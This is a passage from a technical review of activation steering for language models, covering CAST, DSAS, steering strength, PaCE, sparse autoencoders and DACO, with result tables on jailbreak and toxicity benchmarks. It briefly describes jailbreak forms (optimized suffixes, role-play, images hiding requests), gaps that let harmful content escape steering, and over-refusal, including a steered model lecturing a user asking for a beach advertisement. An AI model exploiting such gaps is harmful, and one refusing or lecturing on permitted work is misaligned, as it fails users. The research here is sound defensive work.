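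A fixed push does much more of this, because it moves every activation by the same distance whether or not anything was wrong. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of steering a model away from bananas, a harmless stand-in for toxic content. When a prompt began "Once upon a time", the unsteered model continued with an old man who lived in a forest. With a fixed steering vector, the model continued with "I had to create an instance of the 'User' class", although the prompt had nothing to do with bananas.

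### Checking the prompt first

A ceiling depends only on the reading along the direction it edits, so it doesn't help an operator who wants a model to refuse harmful requests. The operator needs to add a refusal vector when a request is harmful, and harm is a different concept from refusal.

Conditional activation steering (CAST) uses a separate direction for each job. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, call them the condition vector c and the behavior vector v. The edit is

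h′ = h + g·αv

where the gate g is 1 if the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. This similarity equals the cosine between h and c with any minus sign dropped. If c is (1, 0), it is 0.78 for the weapon request and 0.24 for the baking question, so a threshold of 0.5 opens the gate for the first and keeps it shut for the second. (In practice Lee and colleagues squash the entries of the projection with a tanh function before comparing.) Once the gate opens, they add the behavior vector at every later step of the answer.

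The refusal vector comes from 10,000 contrastive pairs, made by attaching 100 typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers to 100 ordinary instructions. For the condition vector, a model wrote 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories, and each was matched with a harmless instruction. Both vectors are first principal components. A grid search then found the layer, threshold and direction of comparison that best separated harmful from harmless training prompts.

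The search also chooses whether the gate opens above or below the threshold, because harmful prompts sometimes have the lower similarity. In Hermes 2 Pro, an open model built on Llama 3, the gate opens when the similarity at layer 7 falls below 0.048. The condition vector therefore captures whatever separates the two sets of prompts, which is not always the amount of harm.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. The table gives refusal rates before and after steering and, for comparison, the rates for an unsteered model that Meta had trained for safety.

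| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B, unsteered | 88.4% | 3.0% |

These are large gains for a method that doesn't change the weights, and all seven steered models showed the same pattern. The test was fairly easy for the gate, though, because the harmful test prompts came from the same 45 categories as the training prompts, and the harmless ones came from the same collection of everyday instructions. Few of those instructions are likely to resemble harmful requests, so the low refusal rates on harmless prompts are weak evidence about over-refusal.

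Operators can combine gates into rules, such as refusing a prompt if it contains hate speech or asks for a legal opinion. Reversing the comparison gives the opposite rule, so that a health assistant refuses everything that isn't about health. Such reversed rules also blocked kinds of prompts absent from training, such as requests for gambling advice. They worked better when the allowed topic was far from the others in meaning. For example, restricting a model to hate speech blocked other topics more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions did. Rules can also interfere with one another. Lee and colleagues found that removing refusal for some topics could weaken the refusals they had added for others.

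### Setting the strength for each token

CAST's gate is either open or shut, and once open it stays open for the rest of the answer. Toxic text may come down to a few words in an otherwise harmless passage. Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS), the method that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues propose, sets the strength separately for each token at each layer:

h′ = (1 − g(h))·h + g(h)·T(h)

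T is any steering edit, and g(h) is a number between 0 and 1. If T subtracts 3v, and g is 0.9 for the weapon request and 0.1 for the baking question, the edited activations are (2.3, 4) and (0.7, 4). The baking question's activation still moves, by 0.3 instead of 3.

The function g is a probe, a logistic regression that estimates the probability that an activation comes from unwanted text. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained one probe per layer on 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless control sentences, and used another 32 harmless sentences to define the steering target. A probe can separate only 64 examples by chance when each activation has thousands of entries, so they first reduced the activations to five principal components.

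DSAS trains each probe on the average activation of a whole sentence because the individual tokens have no labels. A toxic sentence contains many harmless tokens, which pull its average toward the harmless side. In Gemma 2 2B, the distance between the tokens that the probes rated as clearly toxic and those they rated as clearly harmless was 2.84 times the distance between the toxic and harmless sentence averages. A steering vector based on sentence averages is therefore too short for the toxic tokens, and DSAS works best at about twice the usual strength.

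The main test used prompts designed to draw out toxic text. Each method used the strength that gave the least toxicity while raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. The table shows how toxic a separate classifier rated the resulting text. Fixed addition here means contrastive activation addition.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
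|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Fixed addition | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Fixed addition with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

DSAS improved on fixed addition in all three models, at almost the same MMLU accuracy. The improvement on Gemma was only one point, because fixed addition already worked well there, but perplexity also fell from 15.5 to 14.8. DSAS also beat AlphaSteer, which learns an edit meant to leave harmless activations unchanged, on all three models. CAST came close to DSAS on the larger Qwen model and kept more of the model's MMLU accuracy (74.3% compared with 73.0%), but on Gemma it did much worse than fixed addition. Each strength was chosen on the test prompts, so every steered result looks somewhat better than it would in use.

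DSAS accepts any edit as T, so it can also be combined with LinEAS, which learns its edit by gradient descent. The combination reduced toxicity to 4.0%, 2.3% and 12.8%. Training the gate and the edit together gave mixed results. One version reached 0.9% on Gemma but 6.1% on the small Qwen model, where training them separately worked better.

DSAS depends on how well its probes work. A probe that has learned nothing gives values near 0.5 for all tokens, so DSAS becomes ordinary steering at about half strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues regard this as a safe way to fail. It is no worse than steering at a fixed strength, but it brings back the problem of steering harmless inputs.

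### How strong a push

Most of these edits have a strength or threshold that someone must choose. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what happens as the strength of an added vector grows. They studied a simplified model in which the output scores depend linearly on the steered activation. If the vector is a difference in means and the model has learned its training data perfectly, their definitions imply that

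new probability of a token ∝ old probability × e^(αM)

A token's M is its average log-probability after texts with the concept minus its average log-probability after texts without it. Tokens typical of the concept have a high M.

Suppose an operator steers toward affection, and the next token can be "the", "kind" or "love", with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% and M values of 0, 1 and 2. At strength 2 the probabilities become 43%, 31% and 26%, so the output is still varied but leans toward affection. At strength 4 they are 3%, 14% and 84%, and the model will write "love" almost regardless of the sentence. The probability of "kind" rises and then falls, although the word fits the concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that nearly all tokens follow this pattern, with those outside the target concept peaking earlier, and that only the tokens with the highest M keep rising.

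This explains why steering has no visible effect below the useful range of strengths and produces repetitive or broken text above it. The peaks also shift with the context, so the best strength varies by prompt, which is an argument for methods like DSAS. Real models have many nonlinear layers after the edit, and real concepts are not the neat sets of words that the theory assumes, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues still found the predicted patterns in experiments on eleven language models.

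### Which layers and tokens

An operator must also choose which layers and token positions to edit. An early layer may not have computed the concept yet, and a late edit leaves few layers to act on the change. Between these extremes, the best layer depends on both the concept and the model. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), the best layer for refusal was 20 in a Qwen model, 10 in a Llama model and 8 in a Mistral model. For sycophancy, the best layers in the same models were 14, 14 and 19.

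The best layer to steer also differs from prompt to prompt. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how steeply a model's preference for the desired answer rose with steering strength, using 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about the model's persona and about risky behaviors. Choosing the best layer for each question, rather than the best single layer for each behavior, improved this measure by an average of 55% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86% on Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in the Llama model and 6.5 in the Qwen model.

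These figures are upper limits, because finding the best layer for each question required trying every layer and knowing the right answer. Gadgil and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the best layer from the prompt. Its choices also consistently beat a fixed layer. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) chooses how many layers to steer, and which ones, for each prompt.

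Gadgil and colleagues edit the activation only at the last token of the text so far. Each new token is the last one when the model processes it, so this steers the whole answer but leaves the prompt unchanged except at its final token. Lu and colleagues apply their floor at every token, including those in the prompt.

Any of these choices can trade safety against capability. Lu and colleagues had to cap several neighboring layers at once to get a useful effect. They tried blocks of different sizes at different depths, and compared the drop in harmful answers with the change in scores on four capability tests. The best block was 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, both in the later half of the model.

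Tuning an edit for safety alone can badly damage the model. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added a vector to the output of the MLPs in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, toxicity fell to 0%, but perplexity rose above 100 and MMLU accuracy fell below chance. Adding the DSAS gate did not help, so a gate can't fix an edit made in the wrong place.

### Running time

The edits add little computation. Adding a vector takes one addition per entry of the activation, and the DSAS gate takes about two more operations per entry, while the layer's own work grows with the square of the number of entries. On an Nvidia A100 chip, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that fixed addition slowed text generation by 1% to 3% and DSAS by 4% to 7%. The small Qwen model, for example, went from 26.9 tokens per second to 26.2 with fixed addition and 24.9 with DSAS. DSAS also delayed the first token by up to 8.5%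 when the prompt was short, but by under 2% for longer prompts on the 7-billion-parameter model.

Tuning usually takes longer, because a search over layers requires steering the model at each candidate layer and scoring the results. *TopoSteer* (2026) avoids these trial runs by using the activations already recorded for extracting the vectors to choose layers. Gadgil and colleagues still need the full search, but training their predictor afterwards takes less than a minute. Lee and colleagues report that most of their CAST experiments take under an hour to reproduce, with most of that time spent on the grid search for the gate.

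## Sparse concept dictionaries

Adding, projecting, rotating and capping all work with one concept direction at a time. Because concept directions overlap, an edit aimed at one concept also changes others. A concept dictionary, a large set of concept directions, is meant to prevent this. The operator first estimates how much of each concept an activation contains, then removes only the unwanted concepts.

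### Removing red from a red apple

Luo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a red apple. Suppose the direction for red is (1, 0) and the direction for apple is (0.6, 0.8). An activation with 2 units of red and 3 units of apple is

2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 2.4)

An operator who wants to remove the red and keep the apple should end up with 3 units of apple, which is (1.8, 2.4). Orthogonal projection removes the full 3.8 along red and leaves (0, 2.4). But only 2 of that 3.8 came from red, and the other 1.8 came from apple, whose direction points partly along red. The result is 37 degrees away from apple and equals 3 units of apple minus 1.8 units of red, so the edit has subtracted more red than was there.

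Subtracting 2 units of red would work here, but that fixed amount would be wrong for an activation with more or less red.

Oblique projection works out the amount from the activation itself. It solves for the amounts of red (r) and apple (a) that add up to the activation:

r + 0.6a = 3.8
0.8a = 2.4

The second equation gives a = 3, and the first then gives r = 2. Setting r to 0 leaves the 3 units of apple intact.

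This works only if the dictionary contains apple. If it contains only red, the best available explanation of the activation is 3.8 units of red, and removing them does the same damage as orthogonal projection. The dictionary therefore needs many harmless concepts to account for their own share of the activation.

A larger dictionary creates a different problem, because the same activation can then be broken down in more than one way. If we add cherry, with the direction (0.8, 0.6), the activation also equals 0.6 units of red plus 4 units of cherry, so removing red takes away 0.6 units instead of 2. When a dictionary has more directions than an activation has entries, there are usually infinitely many such decompositions.

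Sparse coding chooses among the combinations of concepts that could produce an activation by preferring few active concepts and small weights. It assumes that any one text involves only a few of the thousands of concepts in the dictionary. This preference can select the wrong concepts. Suppose a two-dimensional space has directions for red, cherry and apple, and an activation could be either red and cherry, with weights that add up to 4.6, or red and apple, with weights that add up to 5. Preferring small weights selects cherry even if the text is about an apple. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) summarizes when exact recovery is possible. Few enough concepts must be active, and their directions must be distinct enough that two different sparse combinations never produce the same activation. The example is not sparse, because two of its three concepts are active in only two dimensions.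 Real activations have thousands of dimensions, which helps, but a dictionary that contains both "murder" and "kill" will still have some directions that are hard to tell apart.

### How PaCE works

Parsimonious Concept Engineering (PaCE), which Luo and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies oblique projection to language models. Its concepts are the 40,000 most frequent words in the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts. GPT-4 wrote about 30 short scenarios for each word, using passages from Wikipedia. In one scenario for "loyal", you stand by your best friend during a difficult time. The resulting dataset, PaCE-1M, has more than 1.2 million scenarios.

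Luo and colleagues place each scenario in a template that names the concept, run the model to be steered on it, and record the activation of the last token. They subtract activations for other concepts and take the first principal component of the differences, following Zou and colleagues. They build a separate dictionary this way for each of 19 layers.

GPT-4 then decides which concepts to remove for a particular task. For detoxification, it would remove "harmful" but keep "bird" and "laptop". The same directions can be reused for a new task once the concepts have been sorted again.

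When the model answers a prompt, PaCE decomposes the activation z by finding the weights c that minimize

½|z − Σ cᵢvᵢ|² + α(τ Σ|cᵢ| + (1 − τ)½ Σ cᵢ²)

The first part measures how much of the activation the weighted sum of directions misses. The rest is the elastic net, a penalty on the weights. Penalizing their absolute values (the L1 penalty) pushes small weights to exactly zero, while penalizing their squares tends to spread weight among similar directions instead of picking one. Luo and colleagues set τ to 0.95, so the penalty is mostly L1, and α to 0.05.

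PaCE then sets the weights of the undesirable concepts to zero:

z′ = z − (sum of cᵢvᵢ over the undesirable concepts)

Everything else stays, including the residual, the part of the activation that the dictionary could not capture. Sparse coding normally discards the residual as noise, but Luo and colleagues keep it because it may contain useful information such as grammar. This also keeps any harmful content that the dictionary misses.

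PaCE's weights can be negative, so the sign of a principal component doesn't affect the result. Reversing a direction also reverses the sign of its weight, which leaves their product unchanged. But when a direction points toward a harmful concept and its weight is negative, zeroing the weight increases the amount of that concept in the activation, just as orthogonal projection can.

In the experiments, PaCE used the 10,000 most frequent concepts and removed the 50 that GPT-4 ranked most undesirable. It solved for the weights once, when the model produced the first new token, and reused them for the rest of the answer. From the second token on, it therefore subtracted a fixed vector at each layer, much like ordinary vector addition, except that the vector depended on the prompt.

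### Is vector addition a special case?

Luo and colleagues say that orthogonal projection and vector addition are both special cases of oblique projection. They are right about orthogonal projection, because oblique projection reduces to it when the dictionary contains only the undesirable directions and the weights are not penalized. Their claim about vector addition needs closer examination.

Their proof uses a dictionary with one direction v of length 1 and a squared penalty, known as ridge. It minimizes

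|z − cv|² + λc² = |z|² − 2(z·v)c + (1 + λ)c²

This expression is smallest at

c = (z·v) / (1 + λ)

for any λ above −1. By choosing λ, an operator can make the edit subtract any positive amount from an activation with a positive reading. In that sense the edit reproduces vector addition.

Unlike vector addition, which subtracts the same amount from every activation, this edit subtracts in proportion to the activation's reading along v. Suppose two activations have readings of 5 and 1. With λ = 2/3, the edit subtracts 3 from the first reading and 0.6 from the second. To subtract 3 from the second, λ would have to be −2/3, which rewards large weights instead of penalizing them. If the reading is 0, no value of λ moves the activation. If it is negative, the edit pushes the activation toward the concept.

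With a fixed λ, the edit is a partial projection that removes the same share of every reading, here 60%. It matches vector addition only if someone chooses a new λ for each activation, which requires already knowing the right amount. PaCE doesn't depend on this claim, but a proof that treats each activation separately is little evidence that a single rule will work on all of them.

### What PaCE achieved

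The 2024 tests used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, which are far behind current models. To test safety, Luo and colleagues used prompts from SafeEdit, a collection of jailbreaks, and kept only those that had already worked on the unsteered model. The table lists the smaller model's results first. Its safety column covers requests involving physical harm, one of nine categories.

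| Method | Safety score | MMLU | Perplexity | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 22.6%, 13.6% | 43.4%, 54.9% | 3.51, 2.48 | 0.041, 0.076 |
| Prompting | 72.0%, 78.0% | 15.4%, 52.1% | 3.04, 2.22 | not reported |
| Vector addition | 60.7%, 47.4% | 29.0%, 51.6% | 7.58, 2.75 | 0.062, 0.109 |
| Orthogonal projection | 74.9%, 51.4% | 34.1%, 52.9% | 3.73, 2.88 | 0.514, 0.780 |
| PaCE | 80.8%, 99.3% | 37.1%, 54.1% | 3.52, 2.85 | 0.119, 0.149 |

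On the larger model, PaCE was the safest method in all nine categories and lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one point. On the smaller model, other methods were safer in three categories, including pornography, and PaCE lowered MMLU accuracy by 6.3 points. Removing harmful concepts should ideally not affect MMLU accuracy, because the questions are harmless. PaCE still reduced accuracy less than vector addition or projection did.

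Luo and colleagues also tested PaCE on biographical facts and on hostile language about minority groups. A fluency score based on short word sequences rose from 7.20 to 7.91 on the smaller model and fell from 7.63 to 7.48 on the larger one.

PaCE's lead depended on the type of attack. AdvBench attacks append an optimized string of text to a harmful request. PaCE scored 96.7% against these attacks on the smaller model, compared with 94.5% for simple vector addition. Luo and colleagues suggest that any of the methods can catch such strings because they amount to plain malicious concepts, while role-play and stories mix harmful concepts with harmless ones.

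PaCE nearly triples the time per token on the smaller model, which is plausible for a method that has to solve an optimization problem. The twelvefold slowdown in the table for projection is odd, because projecting out one direction requires one multiplication and one subtraction per entry of the activation, plus a sum, and should take about as long as vector addition. The slowdown probably comes from how the team programmed projection, so the table is weak evidence that PaCE is the faster method.

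A bigger problem with the comparison of safety scores is that PaCE removed 50 concepts, while vector addition and projection each removed only "harmful". Luo and colleagues say that applying either edit to 50 directions without a decomposition would move the activation too far and ruin the text. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't show how much of PaCE's advantage comes from the decomposition and how much from targeting more concepts.

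Their ablation, which adds the parts of the method one at a time on the smaller model, gives a partial answer:

| Version of PaCE | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Small dictionary of emotions, remove "disgust" | 50.2% |
| Dictionary of 10,000 concepts, remove "harmful" | 57.6% |
| Remove a hand-picked cluster of related concepts | 62.3% |
| Remove the 10 concepts GPT-4 ranked worst | 65.1% |
| Remove the 50 concepts GPT-4 ranked worst | 76.5% |

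The largest gain, 11.4 points, came from removing 50 concepts instead of 10. The second row is the closest to a fair comparison with the other methods, because PaCE removes the same single concept they do. Averaged over the nine categories, vector addition and projection each scored about 59%, roughly the same as PaCE's 57.6%. The ablation may not have used exactly the same prompts, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that decomposition helps mainly by making it safe to remove many concepts at once, and much less by removing one concept more precisely.

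### Dictionaries that a network learns

PaCE needs someone to list the concepts in advance, whereas the SAEs that Zhao and colleagues used to clean steering vectors learn a dictionary from the model's activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. The largest had about 34 million features.

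An SAE's encoder computes the strength of each feature from the activation x:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts the vectors eᵢ and dᵢ and the offsets b to minimize, on average over many activations,

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty that keeps most features at zero. It multiplies each strength by |dᵢ|, the length of its direction, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without making the code sparser.

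The encoder and decoder use different vectors for the same feature. In the red apple example, the encoder can recover the 2 units of red from (3.8, 2.4) with the vector (1, −0.75), because 3.8 − 0.75 × 2.4 = 2. The negative entry cancels apple's contribution, but the direction that adds or removes red is still (1, 0). *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) also treats the encoder as a detector and takes its steering directions from the decoder. A probe can likewise differ from a difference in means because the probe cancels the contributions of other features.

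On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction could thus discard up to a third of that variance. Feature clamping avoids this loss. Templeton and colleagues run the encoder, set one feature to a chosen value a, decode the result, and add back the original reconstruction error, x − x̂. Most terms cancel, leaving

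x′ = x + (a − fᵢ)dᵢ

Clamping a feature to 0 is therefore an oblique projection that uses the encoder's estimate of how much to remove. In the example, clamping red to 0 gives (1.8, 2.4), and clamping it to 10 gives (11.8, 2.4). Clamping to a high value works like vector addition, except that it adds less when the feature is already active.

Clamping can have specific effects. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to errors in code, such as a misspelled variable or a division by zero. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for a correct program. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum on a program with a bug, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the bug. Clamping another feature, which tracks addition, to five times its maximum led the model to explain that a function that multiplies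 1 by 2 returns 3.

These are selected examples, and the clamped values are far outside the normal range, which never includes negative strengths. They show that a feature's direction can affect behavior in a way that matches its apparent meaning, as did the later public demonstration Golden Gate Claude. They don't show that a moderate edit would be reliable. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) used milder values, clamping features for hazards to one or two times their average strength in correctly detected cases. It reports that mechanistic methods failed to correct a model's errors despite its nearly perfect internal representations.

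### Joining the two kinds of dictionary

*Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents DACO, a method that combines PaCE's approach with SAEs. PaCE's directions have known meanings, but they come from synthetic sentences and may fit real activations poorly. SAE directions fit the activations but have no labels. DACO is for models that take images as well as text, whose users can hide part of a harmful request in a picture. Two of its authors, Jinqi Luo and René Vidal, also worked on PaCE.

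They begin with 15,661 concepts from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. For each concept, they search a large collection of captioned images for 50 pairs that illustrate it and take another 50 from the worst matches as a contrast. They rank pairs by multiplying the similarity scores of the caption and the image, which favors pairs in which both match the concept. Two scores of 0.5 give 0.25, for example, while scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09, even though the averages are equal. Each concept's direction is the difference in means between its 50 good matches and its 50 bad ones. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, rates the concepts as desirable or undesirable.

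Next, DACO initializes an SAE's decoder with these directions and trains the SAE on the model's activations. Training changes the directions, so the original labels may no longer fit. To label the trained features, DACO averages the directions of the most undesirable concepts and marks a feature as undesirable if its cosine similarity to that average is at least 0.89. It labels desirable features in the same way.

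To steer the model, DACO sets the undesirable features to zero and adds 0.7 units of every desirable feature. The amount it removes depends on the activation, but the addition is always the same, which makes it an ordinary fixed steering vector. Raising the 0.7 made responses safer but lowered scores on MMMU, a set of multiple-choice questions about images from 30 subjects. DACO edits five layers for only the first 50 tokens of an answer. Luo and colleagues say this window is effective even for role-play prompts that delay the harmful part.

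The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The safety scores come from a judge model that gives half a point to controversial answers. "PaCE's projection" means elastic-net sparse coding on the new dictionary of images and captions, without an SAE.

| Method | JailBreakV-28K safety | MM-SafetyBench safety | MMMU | Added time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 54.3% | 65.2% | 54.6% | – |
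| Prompting | 62.2% | 71.1% | 51.6% | not reported |
| Vector addition | 67.5% | 73.5% | 44.1% | 10.8% |
| PaCE's projection | 75.2% | 84.0% | 49.6% | 49.4% |
| DACO | 84.1% | 98.4% | 52.1% | 14.6% |

This comparison is fairer than the 2024 one because vector addition used 20 concepts instead of one. DACO also gave the safest answers on the two other models in the study. On LLaVA 1.6, it raised the JailBreakV-28K score from 20.3% to 80.3%, and MMMU accuracy fell from 34.6% to 33.1%. On InternVL 3.5, safety rose from 64.9% to 97.0%, but MMMU accuracy fell by more than four points.

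DACO caused little over-refusal. On MOSSBench, which pairs harmless questions with images that look risky, the unsteered model refused 9% of the time. It refused 11% of the time with DACO, 12% with PaCE's projection, 18% with vector addition, and 22% with prompting. In one example, a user wanted an advertisement for a family beach, and the picture included cigarettes. With vector addition, the model lectured the user about smoking. With DACO, it mentioned that smoking is harmful and then wrote the advertisement.

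The curated dictionary seems to be only part of the reason for DACO's success. On JailBreakV-28K, using the dictionary to initialize an L1 SAE raised safety from 73.6% to 80.8%. But a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features rather than using an L1 penalty, reached 82.2% without that initialization and 84.1% with it. Luo and colleagues also tested a steering method that contrasts activations on multimodal and single-format queries instead of using a concept dictionary. It scored 77.2% on JailBreakV-28K, slightly better than PaCE's projection, with an MMMU accuracy of 48.8%. So a large dictionary alone doesn't guarantee better steering than a well-chosen contrast.

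### What sparsity buys

Many sets of concept weights can produce the same activation, and they can differ in how much weight they give to a concept such as red. In principle, sparsity resolves this ambiguity by favoring the set with the fewest active concepts. A short list of active concepts is also easier to inspect than thousands of small weights.

There is less evidence that sparsity improves steering. Luo and colleagues varied PaCE's penalty on the smaller Llama model. The safety score was 68.9% with only the squared penalty, which does not push coefficients to exactly zero. It was 72.0% with their mostly L1 mixture, 66.5% with a pure L1 penalty, and 65.4%, the lowest, with a mixture containing 35% L1. The squared penalty came within 3.1 points of their mixture, which suggests that sparsity is not the main source of PaCE's benefit. Jørgensen and Hansen likewise found in 2026 that high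 sparsity may not be crucial for steering with SAEs.

Sparse methods can also get the weights wrong, because the L1 penalty shrinks every weight, including those of concepts that are present. For example, if one direction has a reading of 3 and the L1 penalty is 1, minimizing ½(3 − c)² + |c| gives c = 2. An edit that removes 2 units leaves a third of the concept in place. Choi and colleagues correct this by using the penalty only to decide which concepts are active, then solving for those concepts' weights again without the penalty.

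Another source of error is an SAE's encoder, which estimates all the weights in one pass instead of solving for them separately on each activation. In the DACO experiments, the encoder took 0.0017 seconds per token, compared with 0.0772 seconds for the elastic-net solver. To measure the loss of accuracy, Choi and colleagues made artificial activations from known directions and weights. In the easiest case, they used 3,072 directions, with about 60 active at a time. The directions learned by a standard SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true ones, but the encoder's weights had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true weights. Solving for the weights on each activation, with the same learned directions, raised the correlation to 0.98.

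That remedy depends on having the right directions. With 12,288 true directions, the average similarity dropped to 0.37, and solving for the weights again raised their correlation only from 0.16 to 0.17. Recovery was also worse when some concepts were much rarer than others, as they are in real text. Choi and colleagues' own method solves for the weights throughout training and discourages similar directions from being active together. It recovered the directions and weights almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings.

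Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so the new method was tested by comparing training runs. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn quite different dictionaries. Compared with the average of six kinds of SAE, the new method's directions were 17.6% more consistent between runs and its weights were 35.9% more consistent. This variation is a concern for an operator who wants to remove a single feature for a harmful concept, since a second training run might have divided the concept up differently. More consistent dictionaries do not necessarily steer better.

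Sparsity can create gaps in what a feature detects. Suppose an SAE has features for "weapon" and "grenade". Describing a grenade with both features incurs a higher sparsity penalty than using a single grenade feature whose direction already includes the idea of a weapon. Training may therefore leave the weapon feature inactive on text about grenades, a problem known as feature absorption. Clamping the weapon feature to zero would then leave the grenade feature unchanged. *HiPACE* (2026) looked for the effects of absorption in real SAE dictionaries and found a signal in families of related features. Its intervention tests also indicated that these families matter for the model's behavior.

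### Missing concepts and wrong labels

If a harmless concept is missing from the dictionary, its share of the activation may go to a harmful concept with a similar direction, and the edit then removes too much. If a harmful concept is missing, the edit removes too little or nothing. For instance, if the dictionary contains only apple, the best explanation of the red apple is 4.2 units of apple plus a residual. The red is split between the apple weight and the residual, and the edit removes neither.

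Even very large dictionaries are incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. About 65% of that SAE's 34 million features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Concepts that appeared more often in the training data were much more likely to have a feature. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion live features to include a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. Some of the most dangerous knowledge is also rare, so a dictionary may lack the features needed to suppress it.

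A model can represent a concept that has no feature of its own in the dictionary, and the dictionary may still capture it through a combination of other features. Features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", if both existed, would together identify New York City. But an operator who removed a rare concept this way would also affect everything else that uses those features. Larger dictionaries also split concepts across several features. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE became two in the next and eleven in the largest, so removing one of the eleven would leave most of the San Francisco representation in place.

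Checking that a feature is active only on its concept is easier than checking that it catches every case. Templeton and colleagues had a judge model rate about 1,000 examples for each of four features and found that strong activity almost always matched the feature's label. They had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature responds when its concept appears, though that measurement matters more for removing harmful content.

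Labels are another source of error. DACO's labeling rule uses one average direction for all undesirable concepts, which takes little computation but is crude. For one adversarial query, the nine most active features were closest to the concepts "criminal record", "approbation", "trial", "localization", "quotation", "assessment", "franchise", "aggressiveness" and "capitalization". Most of these words would fit an ordinary business document, though Luo and colleagues read the list as matching the query's harmful intent. Replacing the model that rates the concepts with one from another family changed safety by about one percentage point, so the results don't depend much on that particular rater, although both raters could share the same mistakes.

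Jørgensen and Hansen label features from data instead, using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. A feature gets the label "baseball" if it is active in most posts with that tag and in few other posts. They also require evidence that the feature affects the model's output. With these labels, SAEs steered substantially better than an earlier benchmark had suggested, so some of their apparent weakness came from choosing the wrong features.

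Even correct labels can lead to the wrong result for a particular request. The cluster of concepts that Luo and colleagues removed by hand in the PaCE ablation included "explosive", "assault" and "corruption", which a mining engineer, a lawyer and a historian have legitimate reasons to ask about. Luo and colleagues argue that sparse coding handles ambiguous words because the model's activations already reflect the context, so an activation for "killing time" should lie closer to "spend" and "time" than to "kill". That is plausible for a word with two meanings, but it doesn't help when harmful and harmless requests involve the same concept. Conversely, a request for a dangerous recipe may consist mostly of ordinary concepts such as heating, mixing and measuring, so removing every concept on the undesirable list would leave most of the recipe intact.

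## Geometric evidence on whether concepts are directions

A concept dictionary represents an activation as a weighted sum of concept directions. This makes sense only if concepts add and scale, as they do under the linear representation hypothesis.

### Probes, pushes and the two forms of the claim

Linear probes are good evidence that many concepts can at least be read along a direction. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a linear readout that sorts harmful prompts into ten categories, such as harassment, using only the activation of the prompt's last token. Its average score on 982 test prompts was 0.937, where the score is the chance that a random prompt from a category gets a higher reading than a random prompt outside it. Guessing would score 0.5, and a readout trained on shuffled labels scored 0.497. But the first layer alone gave 0.903, so much of what the readout detects may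 be little more than vocabulary.

Pushing activations along a direction can also change a model's behavior steadily as the push grows. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) moved activations along one direction in eight models. Larger pushes one way steadily increased refusal, and larger pushes the other way reduced it. Random directions worked less well, as did directions matched for how much they disturbed the model's output.

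Results like these cover one concept at a time. They support the weak form of the hypothesis, that some concepts are linear directions, but cannot establish the strong form, that all concepts are. A single real counterexample would refute the strong form.

Researchers have looked for a direction that separates true sentences from false ones, but no direction can do so for every sentence, for logical reasons. *Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) argues this with an argument from the logician Alfred Tarski. For any truth probe, one can write the sentence "This probe rates this sentence false." The sentence is false if the probe rates it true and true if the probe rates it false, so the probe is wrong either way. But the argument works just as well against nonlinear classifiers, so it isn't about geometry, and a probe could fail on such sentences while being right about every sentence anyone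 wants to check.

### Hewitt's two experiments

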